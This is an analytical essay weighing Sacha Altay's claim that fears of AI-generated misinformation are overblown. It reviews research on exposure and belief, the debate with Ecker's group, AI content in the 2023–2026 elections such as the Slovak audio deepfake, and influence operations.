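# Sacha Altay's argument that fears of AI-generated misinformation are overblown

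## Who is Sacha Altay, and how much misinformation does he think people see and believe?

Sacha Altay is a French experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich who studies misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive. In 2023 he and two colleagues argued that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request, would do little to increase the reach or effect of misinformation. They based this on earlier research, much of it Altay's own, into how much false content people see and how readily they believe it.

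Altay did his doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from 2018 to 2021. His supervisor, Hugo Mercier, is a cognitive scientist who thinks people are much harder to persuade than we usually assume, and he became a co-author of the 2023 paper. Altay's thesis was titled *Understanding Misinformation and Fighting for Information*, and his later work often returns to the second part, getting people to accept true news. He spent two years at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford and moved to Zurich in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published his later essay on elections, says he studies why some false beliefs are widespread even though people are mentally equipped to resist them.

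### The fears of 2023

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by the communication researcher Felix Simon with Altay and Mercier, opens with examples of press coverage at the time, including a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It sorts the worries into four: that generative AI might produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, or tailor it to the individual reader, and that chatbots might mislead honest users by accident. Simon, Altay and Mercier call the first three fears overblown. They address the fourth briefly, saying they expected chatbots to mislead some people with low online literacy but saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and put society at risk.

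Before most people had tried a chatbot, 56% of respondents across 46 markets said they worried about telling real from fake news online, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2023.

Experts are more pessimistic. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a science organisation based in Switzerland, surveys researchers every year. Altay was lead author of the 2024 report, which surveyed 412 academics in 66 countries. According to IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), 63% of them expected the information environment to get worse, up from 54% the year before. The same percentage thought that AI-generated text, images, voices and video had already harmed it, and 67% worried about AI's effect over the following five years. The share expecting the information environment to get worse rose to 72% in IPIE's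 *Trust Under Threat* (2025), which had 438 respondents in 76 countries, and to three in four in IPIE (2026).

This counts somewhat against Altay, but "the information environment" covers much more than misinformation, and the experts have worried most about the platforms. In 2024 they ranked the owners of social media companies as the greatest threat. In IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), which Altay edited with Sebastián Valenzuela and Philip Howard, 75% called the lack of platform accountability a major threat. The 2026 respondents again put unaccountable platforms ahead of generative AI, though their concern about AI video was growing. The response rate in 2025 was 17%, and worried people may be likelier to answer. Still, the 63% who saw harm from AI content in 2024 had been asked about AI, and most of them evidently did not share his view. In the 2024 press release,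 Altay reported that experts see generative AI as a "double-edged sword" that could do a lot of good but also make misinformation worse. The 2023 paper had allowed for "at best modest effects" on misinformation, so he disagrees with the pessimists about the size of the harm.

Surveys that ask only about AI disinformation find greater concern. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), 54 international experts rated political video deepfakes (realistic video made or altered with AI) at 6.31 on a seven-point threat scale. Among health threats, they rated AI-generated text highest, at 5.80.

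### How much misinformation people see

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 paper in *Science Advances* by Allen and colleagues, who estimated Americans' daily consumption of all media. Fabricated news, such as "Pope endorses Donald Trump", made up 0.15% of it, according to an article carried by the Pulitzer Center. For someone who consumes eight hours of media a day, that is about 43 seconds. The total includes entertainment, so fabricated stories would be a larger share of *news* alone, but still a small one.

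The average also hides large differences between people. In a sample of more than 660,000 voters on X during the 2020 US presidential election, just over 2,000 "supersharers", or roughly 0.3%, spread 80% of the fake news, according to a news release from AAAS, the American science association. These figures don't show how many people read the fake news, since a link that a supersharer posts fifty times may reach very few people, or the same people fifty times. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that heavy consumers of misinformation seek it out because they have low trust in institutions or are strongly partisan, not because they have special access to it, since it is free and everywhere.

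Other researchers agree with Altay about exposure. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research for *Nature* in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They listed three common misperceptions, one of which is that average exposure to misinformation is high.

The low figures depend on what researchers count. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) distinguish definitions of misinformation by source from definitions by content, and regard neither as perfect. Researchers who define it by source list unreliable websites and count visits or links to them, which misses false claims in respectable newspapers or politicians' speeches. Researchers who define it by content count items that fact-checkers have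 rated false, which misses anything fact-checkers haven't looked at. Both methods miss stories that are accurate in every sentence but misleading as a whole.

This last omission matters a great deal because misleading content can do real damage even if people see very few outright fakes. The same AAAS release describes a study of vaccine content on social media, in which factual but misleading items did 46 times as much to drive vaccine hesitancy as items that fact-checkers had flagged. Some researchers would rather not use "misinformation" so broadly. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who co-wrote the *Nature* review, complained to the reporter of the Pulitzer Center article about people who "want to sweep up everything into this term".

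The narrow definition of misinformation is easier for Altay to defend when the question is about AI, because most people in 2023 feared machine-made fabrications, and the 0.15% figure measures fabrication. But that figure describes the United States before ChatGPT, and Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that nearly all their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. They could not rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere.

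### Whether people believe it

Low exposure to misinformation would be less comforting if people believed whatever they saw. To measure how much people believe, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled existing experiments in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. (Jan Pfänder was a doctoral student whom Altay helped to supervise.) In the typical experiment, people read a mix of true headlines and false ones that fact-checkers had debunked, and rate how accurate each seems. The literature search found 4,982 records, according to slides by Altay and Pfänder (2024). The final analysis covered 67 articles, with 303 effect sizes and 194,438 participants in 40 countries. According to Reporterzy.info's *How do we assess news credibility?*, most participants were American or European, and the participants together rated more than 2,000 news items.

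The first result is that people rated true news as more accurate than false news, an ability called discernment. The pooled difference, measured in standard deviations as Cohen's *d*, was 1.12, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.22. If the two sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen rating of a true story would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one about 79% of the time. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but it still allows for many mistakes.

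The second result is that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Suppose people rate headlines from 1 (certainly false) to 4 (certainly true), and give false stories 1.8 on average and true ones 2.9. Their ratings are then 0.8 away from the right answer on the false stories and 1.1 away on the true ones. Pfänder and Altay found an asymmetry of this sort across the experiments, with a *d* of 0.32 (from 0.24 to 0.39). They conclude that there is more to gain from raising people's acceptance of true news than from lowering their acceptance of false news.

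Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that people are worse at telling true stories from false ones when a story suits their political side. People were much more sceptical of stories that went against their side (*d* = 0.78), but this applied to true and false stories alike.

It is unclear how far this carries over to someone scrolling through a phone, because the experiments ask people to judge accuracy, which already nudges them to think about it. Pfänder and Altay suggest, according to Scimex's *How good are people at spotting fake news?*, that people who fall for false news may lack the motivation to use their skills. Fact-checkers had also picked out and debunked the false items, and such items may be easier to spot than news that is factual but misleading. The choice of items makes the asymmetry more fragile than the discernment result, since a researcher could presumably make it bigger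 or smaller by choosing stranger truths or duller falsehoods. The analysis still rules out the idea that the public cannot tell true news from false at all.

### Why few people share false news, and why so many worry about it

Altay's earlier work suggests one reason why ordinary people share so little false news. In *Why do so few people share fake news? It hurts their reputation*, which appeared online in 2020, Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Mercier ran four experiments with more than 3,600 participants. A source that shared a single fake story among real ones lost more trust than a source gained by sharing a single real story among fakes. Most participants said that someone would have to pay them to share a fake story, even one that suited their politics, and more so if their name was on it. They gave up nothing by saying so, which makes this weaker evidence. The supersharers also show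 that the risk to reputation does not deter everyone, perhaps because their followers do not think less of them for sharing false news.

If people see little misinformation, distinguish it fairly well from accurate information and mostly decline to share it, the level of alarm about it needs explaining. *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), by Altay and Alberto Acerbi, attributes the alarm to the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself. Altay and Acerbi ran two surveys, each with about 300 people in the United Kingdom, and repeated each with about 300 people in the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous respondents thought misinformation was was how much more vulnerable they thought others were than themselves. Respondents saw this gap mostly with strangers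 and less with friends and family. More worried respondents were also more willing to share alarming claims about misinformation.

This correlation explains the worry but doesn't show that it is wrong. The gap could exist because people overestimate how gullible strangers are, which is how Altay and Acerbi interpret it, or because they underestimate their own gullibility. The meta-analysis supports the first interpretation, at least for plain falsehoods.

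### The dispute with Ecker and colleagues

The main published challenge to this view comes from a group of psychologists and other researchers led by Ullrich Ecker of the University of Western Australia. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) dispute the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on what people do. They argue that its prevalence is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied" and that it does affect important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier (2026) replied in the same journal, *American Psychologist*, with *Misinformation is a symptom*, and Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) responded to them with *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*.

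The dispute over prevalence is mostly about how to define misinformation. In the Pulitzer Center article, Jon Roozenbeek, one of Ecker's co-authors, said of fabricated news that "you don't really see it very much". Sander van der Linden, another co-author, debated Mercier on Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), and their discussion made clear that the problem is much larger under a broader definition. Both sides can accept the 0.15% figure and still disagree about whether it is the right one to use.

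The two sides also agree a good deal about causes. Altay and Mercier accept that misinformation should not be ignored, and that it shapes the particular form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. Ecker and colleagues granted in the preprint of their paper that misinformation can also be seen as a symptom of deep-seated problems in society. Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of both of that group's papers, also co-wrote a 2026 report for the European Union on the information space with Altay. Up to this point the two sides differ in emphasis, but the difference affects how they would spend money. Someone who sees misinformation as a symptom will want to spend it on reducing mistrust and polarisation, while someone who sees it as a cause will want to spend some of it on countering misinformation directly.

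The factual disagreement is about what would happen if the misinformation went away. Altay and Mercier think that attitudes and social conditions explain both why people take up misinformation and why they behave as they do. Suppose a parent who deeply distrusts doctors hears that vaccines cause autism, believes it and refuses the vaccine. On this view, the parent would probably have found another reason to refuse without the rumour. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024), an earlier paper by Ecker's group, tests such claims by comparing the actual world with one that is identical except that the misinformation is missing. If behaviour differs between the two, misinformation is a cause, even if there are others. Ecker's group also describes a loop in which distrust makes people susceptible to misinformation, which then deepens the distrust.

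The evidence on how misinformation affects behaviour, which van der Linden and colleagues review in the APA statement, is limited. Across 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-point fall in the average vaccination rate, but declining trust in government could plausibly explain both. Two meta-analyses found that conspiracy beliefs had small effects on behaviour. One of them also found that people's behaviour in the pandemic predicted which Covid conspiracy theories they later believed. That is roughly what Altay and Mercier would expect. Experiments avoid the problem of common causes. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* describes one in which misinformation cut people's intention to get vaccinated by around 6% in the UK and the US. But it measured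 intentions rather than actual vaccinations, and the participants couldn't choose what they read.

The hardest case for Altay and Mercier comes from Italy, where researchers found that media reports of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine lowered childhood immunisation rates. They used a quasi-experimental design, which tries to isolate the effect of the coverage from other factors. If the finding holds, some parents who would have vaccinated their children did not, so the rumour did more than justify refusals that would have happened anyway. Altay could fairly answer that the damage came through media coverage, and so tells us little about fabricated stories on the fringes of the internet, but it is still a case of false information changing what people did.

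Tay and colleagues also want to count indirect effects, and on this point the two sides are furthest from a test that could settle their disagreement. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that some actors now spread falsehoods to create uncertainty and reduce trust in institutions, whether or not anyone believes a given claim. Altay and Mercier treat mistrust as one of the causes of the problem. But if years of misinformation helped produce that mistrust, an experiment that shows people a few headlines and then measures their beliefs will miss most of the effect.

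## Why does he expect generative AI to change little?

Altay and Mercier think people take up misinformation largely because of attitudes they already hold. If so, AI-made misinformation has to persuade the same audience as older misinformation, and most of that audience isn't looking for it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier apply this reasoning to fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. Their argument about quality has needed the most revision since.

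### More misinformation

Generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce, so there will probably be more of it. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that this will increase consumption only if misinformation is scarce now or some people want it and can't find it. They think neither is true. False stories are free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, and many false posts already go unread. Demand is also easy to satisfy, because people want support for a broad narrative and don't much mind which story provides it. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand varies more than supply.

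The argument also relies on attention being limited. A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and using AI to write more articles doesn't give people more time to read them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the later essay on elections, call limited attention the main bottleneck. They argue that even if people used AI only to produce misinformation, the misinformation would have to compete with entertainment, campaign adverts and ordinary news, and most people get their news from a few sources they already know.

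But finite attention only limits the total that people see. False items could still take up a larger share of that total if AI makes them more eye-catching, as it seems to on X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 posts with misleading images or videos that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of image posts as among flagged image posts in general. For videos, the ratio was 1.25. The number of AI-made items also rose over time, often just after the release of a new image or video generator.

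Extra supply seems to get some extra attention, but it is less clear that people believe what they see. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) studied 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 5.06% contained AI-generated content. These posts were also more likely to go viral, but 30% of them were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the other misleading posts. They were also rated slightly less believable, although by a language model. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made posts drew likes more than replies or reposts, and people may like a striking picture without thinking it is real. Both samples also leave out posts that nobody flagged, including AI-made posts that went unnoticed.

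### Breaking news and data voids

The claim that there is no unmet demand looks weakest in the first hours of a war or a disaster, when many people want footage and little of it is genuine. In early March 2026, days after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a fake video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv spread on X. Hundreds of accounts shared it and tens of thousands of people watched it, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, was among those who shared it. He was presumably looking for news, so his case doesn't fit well with Altay's usual account, in which people who consume misinformation go looking for it.

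Altay could answer that without AI people would have shared old footage from some other war. That is plausible, since 75.6% of the flagged videos in Chrysidis and colleagues' data were genuine footage with a false description and only 12.8% were AI-made. But AI can supply exactly the scene people expect, and a fact-checker cannot expose a newly made fake by finding the original. The median time to a first Community Note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. Both delays are long in breaking news, but the difference between them is small, and raters agreed more readily about the AI-made videos once someone had written a note.

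Simon and Altay make a similar concession about "data voids", topics on which little information circulates. They write that AI-made content could have a stronger effect there, but they see no reason why it would outperform authentic content. However, a data void may contain hardly any authentic content to outperform. That leaves their claim that AI-made falsehoods would do no better than human-made ones, which is a claim about quality.

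Health is an obvious place to look for such voids. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of 15 studies, Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues (2026) warn that the technology allows "rapid, scalable manufacture" of convincing false health stories. On X, however, Drolsbach and Pröllochs classed only 2.27% of AI-made misleading posts up to January 2025 as being about health, compared with 9.40% of other misleading posts. But X is a poor guide to what people find when they search for an obscure treatment.

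### Better misinformation

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that anyone who wanted a convincing fake image could already make one in Photoshop, but that most producers of misinformation use "cheap fakes" instead. These are misleading items made without AI, such as a cropped photo or an image taken out of context, and they are good enough for an audience that cares mainly about the narrative. More realism can even make misinformation less effective, since a very polished video may look less authentic and a more plausible story may be duller.

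Simon and Altay also think the source of a video matters more than its quality. In their example, a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can do little to make the person posting it more trustworthy.

The prediction about cheap fakes has held up so far. In the data of Chrysidis and colleagues, which run to January 2026, genuine pictures with false captions made up 60.2% of misleading images, and AI-made images made up 16.3%. But the AI-made share is growing. By 2025, Simon and Altay expected AI-made content to replace some crude fabrications, because a convincing deepfake now takes minutes to make instead of days. They leave open whether the higher quality will make misinformation more persuasive.

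This concession, which they make in a footnote, weakens the original argument more than they acknowledge. In 2023 the popularity of cheap fakes was presented as evidence that producers had little use for realism. But if producers avoided realism mainly because it took time and skill, we can infer little from their past habits about what they will do now, or how well it will work. The Araud case also suggests that realism and trust in the source are more connected than the BBC example implies, because a fake realistic enough to fool a former ambassador gains his credibility when he shares it.

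### The "20 to 100 times" figure

AI can also make reliable news more appealing, for instance by helping journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that the appeal of misinformation would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to "tip the scales". They cite a 2022 paper, *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, in which Acerbi, Altay and Mercier treat 1% to 5% as the realistic range for misinformation's share of the news people consume.

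The multiple follows from those shares. Suppose someone reads 100 news items, 95 reliable and 5 misinformation. Reading 1% more reliable news adds 0.95 of an item. They would have to read 19% more misinformation (0.95 ÷ 5) to add as much. If only 1 of the 100 items is misinformation, the same 1% increase adds 0.99 of an item, and they would have to read 99% more misinformation to match it. In general, if *m* is misinformation's share, the multiple is (1 − *m*) ÷ *m*.

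The multiple falls quickly as *m* rises, from 9 at a share of 10% to 4 at 20%, so the dispute with Ecker's group over how broadly to define misinformation matters here too. Acerbi and colleagues use a fairly broad definition, counting all news from sources that regularly publish false, low-quality or hyperpartisan material. But they note that the estimates behind their range cover only news sources, leaving out individuals' own posts, group chats and memes. Much AI-made content presumably circulates there.

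Their paper also contains a simulation in which 1,000 artificial readers accept 60% of the reliable news they meet and 30% of the misinformation. The score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of false ones, as a percentage of all news. With misinformation at 5% of news, Acerbi and colleagues report that eliminating all belief in it improves the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Calculating it by hand gives a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, which is still very small, because eliminating belief in misinformation adds 1.5 points to the score (30% of 5) and each one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95 (1% of 95).

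An appendix, *Second extension of the model*, adds feedback, so that misinformation's share grows each time a reader accepts a false item and shrinks each time a reader accepts a reliable one. Misinformation took over only when the first effect was 100 times as strong as the second. This result deserves less weight because that version can only end with no misinformation or with nothing but misinformation, and neither outcome resembles any real country.

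More seriously, the calculation weighs every item equally, though one false story may do unusual harm. Acerbi and colleagues admit that their model leaves this out. They reply that a reliable item could counter each false one, and would then do as much good as the false one did harm. They add that much misinformation that looks dangerous seems to have had minimal effects. The first reply works only if the correction reaches the same people in time, since a fact check the next day does little for someone who has already sent money to a scammer.

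Harm does seem to be very uneven. For *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues examined 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact of items that may have involved AI. They judged that 46 of the items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. These are judgements about potential harm, and the fact-checkers were sure that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Still, the findings give some support to both sides, because most of the items had little or no potential for harm, but an average over all of them would tell you little about the 46 that had more.

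Simon and Altay have since made a concession about the ratio. In 2023 the three authors knew of no argument that AI would help misinformation massively more than reliable news, but by 2025 Simon and Altay assumed that cheaper high-quality production would help producers of misinformation proportionally more than newsrooms. News organisations already have money to produce good work, and they use AI cautiously to protect their reputations, while people who fabricate stories have little to lose if caught.

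They don't estimate the size of this advantage, but if there is one, the ratio is not very informative. If AI did nothing for the appeal of reliable news, even a tiny gain for misinformation would pass the test. The low starting level of misinformation is a better defence. If misinformation is 5 items in 100 and AI increases it by half, the reader sees 7.5 false items alongside the same 95 reliable ones. That is worse than before, but far from the "Armageddon" of the 2023 headlines.

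### Do readers find AI-made misinformation more credible?

The largest single experiment suggests that news items made by AI are only slightly more likely to be believed or shared than those made by people. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person rated eight short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine, four true and four false. In each group of four, people had made two items and OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the other two, including the images. Participants did not know which were which. They rated 47% of the AI-made items as mostly or completely real, against 44% of the human-made ones. Whether an item was true made much more difference, as they gave that rating to 57% of true items and 34% of false ones. Willingness to share was nearly the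 same for AI-made items (31%) and human-made ones (29%).

This supports Altay's argument, with some reservations. GPT-4o worked from headlines that people had already written, so the experiment tests whether AI can improve a false story more than whether it can invent a good one. It used only 24 items, all about one war, and much stronger models have come out since. The survey also omitted each item's publisher, which is the information Altay thinks people rely on most.

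A 2026 IPIE meta-analysis fits his argument less well. It combined 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* reports that people rate AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while scepticism about AI-made visuals has grown. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both hold scientific posts at IPIE, go further and write that people now often find false machine-written text *more* credible than true information.

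That is hard to reconcile with the European survey, where false AI-made items scored well below true ones. The word "often" may allow for many exceptions, or the items may have differed, since a false headline about a famous war is easier to check against what one already knows than a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject. Readers can't rely on recognising AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news from six language models and could not reliably tell it from human writing.

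If the trend in text is real, part of the 2023 argument doesn't apply to it, because Photoshop and cheap fakes involve pictures, where the public is becoming harder to fool. Altay can still reply that lying in plain text has always been free, and that these experiments showed the text to people who might never have seen it otherwise. The experiments measure how credible a false item seems once someone reads it, which is only one step towards changing what that person does.

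### Personalised misinformation

Some people fear that AI will be used for microtargeting, which means sending people messages chosen to fit data about their traits or views. AI could in principle write a different message for every voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that this makes messages cheaper to create but not to deliver. A campaign still has to find the right people, pay a platform to reach them and hope they look. US campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts for the 2024 presidential election, according to figures Simon and Altay cite.

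Even messages that reach people change few minds. The best evidence comes from field experiments, which compare real voters who received campaign messages with similar voters who did not. Simon and Altay rely on two studies. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 such experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The average effect in nine new experiments of their own was also zero. In 2023 Aggarwal and colleagues reported on an eight-month social media campaign aimed at about 2 million persuadable voters, in which 1,711,547 people received an average of 754 adverts each. The campaign had small effects on turnout, which the researchers could detect only because the experiment was so large.

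A small effect on turnout can still decide a close election. These experiments also tested ordinary campaigning, in contests where voters already knew much about the parties. A false story that seems to come from a neighbour might affect voters differently, and it might spread without paid adverts, as AI-made posts on X do when they go viral. Viral posts, however, are by definition not personalised.

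Simon and Altay report a study by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), which found that political messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but that microtargeting, or tailoring them to the reader, did not make them significantly more persuasive overall than generic messages. Some other studies find much larger benefits from microtargeting, but they tend to ask people how persuasive a message *seems*, and people rate messages as more persuasive when they already agree with them. Hackenburg and Margetts instead measured participants' attitudes after they had read the messages.

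This is good evidence against the fear of personalisation in one-way messages, though not in chatbots that can argue back. It is less reassuring about AI persuasion in general, because the generic messages also worked, and anyone can send those without collecting data on the recipients.

One of the 2023 premises no longer holds. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that language models held no direct information about their users, which severely limited how personal their output could be. By 2025 Simon and Altay described chatbots that remember users' preferences, and experiments in which models guessed people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. They now put more weight on other obstacles. Data about voters is patchy and goes out of date, AI companies are unlikely to let campaigns target users inside their chatbots, and campaigns rarely use the tools they have. Most spending on targeted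 political adverts goes to adverts that select people by a single criterion, such as gender. Campaigns may start to use their tools more, since one reason they made little use of AI in 2024 was that staff didn't know how, and the software keeps getting easier to use.

### Where the argument applies

Simon and Altay explicitly leave autocracies aside, and they rely on evidence from rich democracies, which affects both their numbers and their general reasoning. The 1% to 5% range comes from studies of the United States and Europe, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that misinformation may be more common in the global south. The argument that a flood of AI content would change little also depends on people having outlets they can turn to when they are unsure. Simon and Altay grant that such a flood would be worrying where people don't know whom to trust and have little control over what they see.

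The newer experiments do little to fill this gap. Stefkovics and Gere surveyed only European countries, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka say the studies in the IPIE meta-analysis come overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that generative AI might also do more good in countries with weaker media.

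## What did AI-made misinformation do in elections from 2023 to 2026?

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024, so the prediction by Altay and his co-authors was soon tested. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay conclude that it held up. They think AI content was probably more common in the 2024 campaigns than ever before, but mattered far less than what politicians said and did.

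There is fairly good evidence on how much AI content people made, patchy evidence on how many voters saw it, and almost none on whether it changed any votes.

### How much AI content turned up

The most informative count comes from India, where Garimella and Chauchard analysed 2 million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 viral messages, fewer than two dozen contained AI-made content. Most of the other counts that Simon and Altay collect come from fact-checkers. The last two rows of this table come from Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written in early 2024.

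| Collection | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during the 2024 elections | under 1% |
| 1,695 fact checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| US election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| About 1,300 claims that the US fact-checker PolitiFact rated false | 6% (any mention of AI) |
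| More than 300,000 Community Notes on X | just over 1% (any mention of AI) |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election of 2024, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. These counts aren't given as a share of any total, but they are tiny for campaigns that involved hundreds of millions of voters. The institute found no evidence that the cases meaningfully affected the results, though it did find people using AI to stir up hatred of politicians.

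Most of the misleading content took older forms, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had expected. South African voters saw false headlines, claims of voter fraud and pictures taken out of context, and the few AI-made videos were crude. In Bangladesh, fact-checkers mostly dealt with fake quotes and picture cards.

Campaigns used AI a lot, but often for purposes other than misinformation. Indian parties used it to translate their material into the country's many languages and to make deepfakes of dead politicians. In Argentina in 2023, both main presidential candidates used AI to make themselves look strong and their opponent weak, usually in images that were labeled or obviously invented.

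The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. As Simon and Altay report, they found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. They advise looking at the demand for misinformation rather than the supply, as Altay does. The point about cost is convincing for pictures but less so for voices, because faking a politician's voice required a good mimic before voice cloning.

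### The Slovak recording

The best-known case in which AI may have changed an election result was in Slovakia, where an audio clip spread on social media two days before the parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a newspaper journalist how to rig the election and buy votes from the Roma minority.

Thousands of people shared the clip, including a former member of parliament, according to Brookings. Fact-checkers quickly pointed out its strange wording. But Slovak media outlets and politicians must stay silent about the campaign for 48 hours before an election, so few people heard the correction. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not audio, though fact-checkers eventually labeled the post. Robert Fico, the pro-Russian candidate, won the election.

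Some commentators called Slovakia's 2023 election the first to be swung by deepfakes. Simon and Altay disagree, and quote an analysis by Nadal and Jančárik (2024) that calls the idea "reductive". Slovak society was already divided, distrustful of institutions and partly sympathetic to Russia, which would explain both why the deepfake clip spread and why Fico won.

That is a good reason not to credit the clip with the result, but it doesn't show that the clip had no effect. The clip could have shifted the vote by a point or two alongside all those deeper causes. To measure its effect, someone would have had to compare voters who heard it with similar voters who did not, and Simon and Altay rightly call the effect unclear. The case also fits the exception they make for data voids, since the moratorium silenced the outlets people would normally have turned to just as the clip appeared.

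### From few fakes to little effect

Simon and Altay give two reasons for inferring from the low counts of AI-made misinformation that its effects were small. First, campaigns rarely used AI to persuade people in 2024, which limits how many votes it could have changed. Second, if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, even poor data would show signs of it, such as results that differed from the polls or unusual patterns in voter engagement. They conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections". They add that it "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence" and that firm conclusions need much better data.

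Brookings warns that its counts of AI fakes are probably too low, because fact-checkers and volunteers can't get to everything. This affects the number of AI fakes more than their share of false claims, since fact-checkers miss human-made ones too. The share is too low only if AI-made items are more likely to be missed. For pictures and video the opposite may be true, because a new deepfake of a candidate is likely to attract a fact-checker's attention.

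The low shares are decent evidence about images but poor evidence about AI-written text, because a fact-checker can debunk a false article without finding out whether a person or a model wrote it, and readers can't reliably tell. The shares also can't show whether AI increased the total amount of misinformation.

Evidence is also limited on what spreads through private channels. The Indian study is valuable because it examined WhatsApp messages, but it covered only those that had gone viral. Phone calls are even harder to track. Before the New Hampshire primary in early 2024, a robocall used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting. That call was discovered, but Brookings expects similar ones to be harder to spot in state and local races, where fewer people are watching.

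Election results that match the polls are evidence against a large swing in the last days of a campaign, but not against a slow or small one. If AI content changes people's minds in the spring, the autumn polls will already include the change, and the result will match them. Only a late shift would make the result differ from the polls, and ordinary polling errors could easily hide a small one.

### Influence operations

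In September 2024, US intelligence agencies reported that AI was helping to improve and speed up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russian-linked website that published more after adopting AI tools. In their survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. AI evidently saved the site labour, but publishing more does not necessarily bring more readers.

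OpenAI's account of two campaigns in October 2026 gives a better idea of how far AI-made misinformation spread. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them.

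This fits poorly with Simon and Altay's claim that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. Once an editor accepted an article, the operatives could rely on the outlet's reputation instead of having to earn readers' trust themselves. But only about a dozen outlets carried the stories, and the operation's AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

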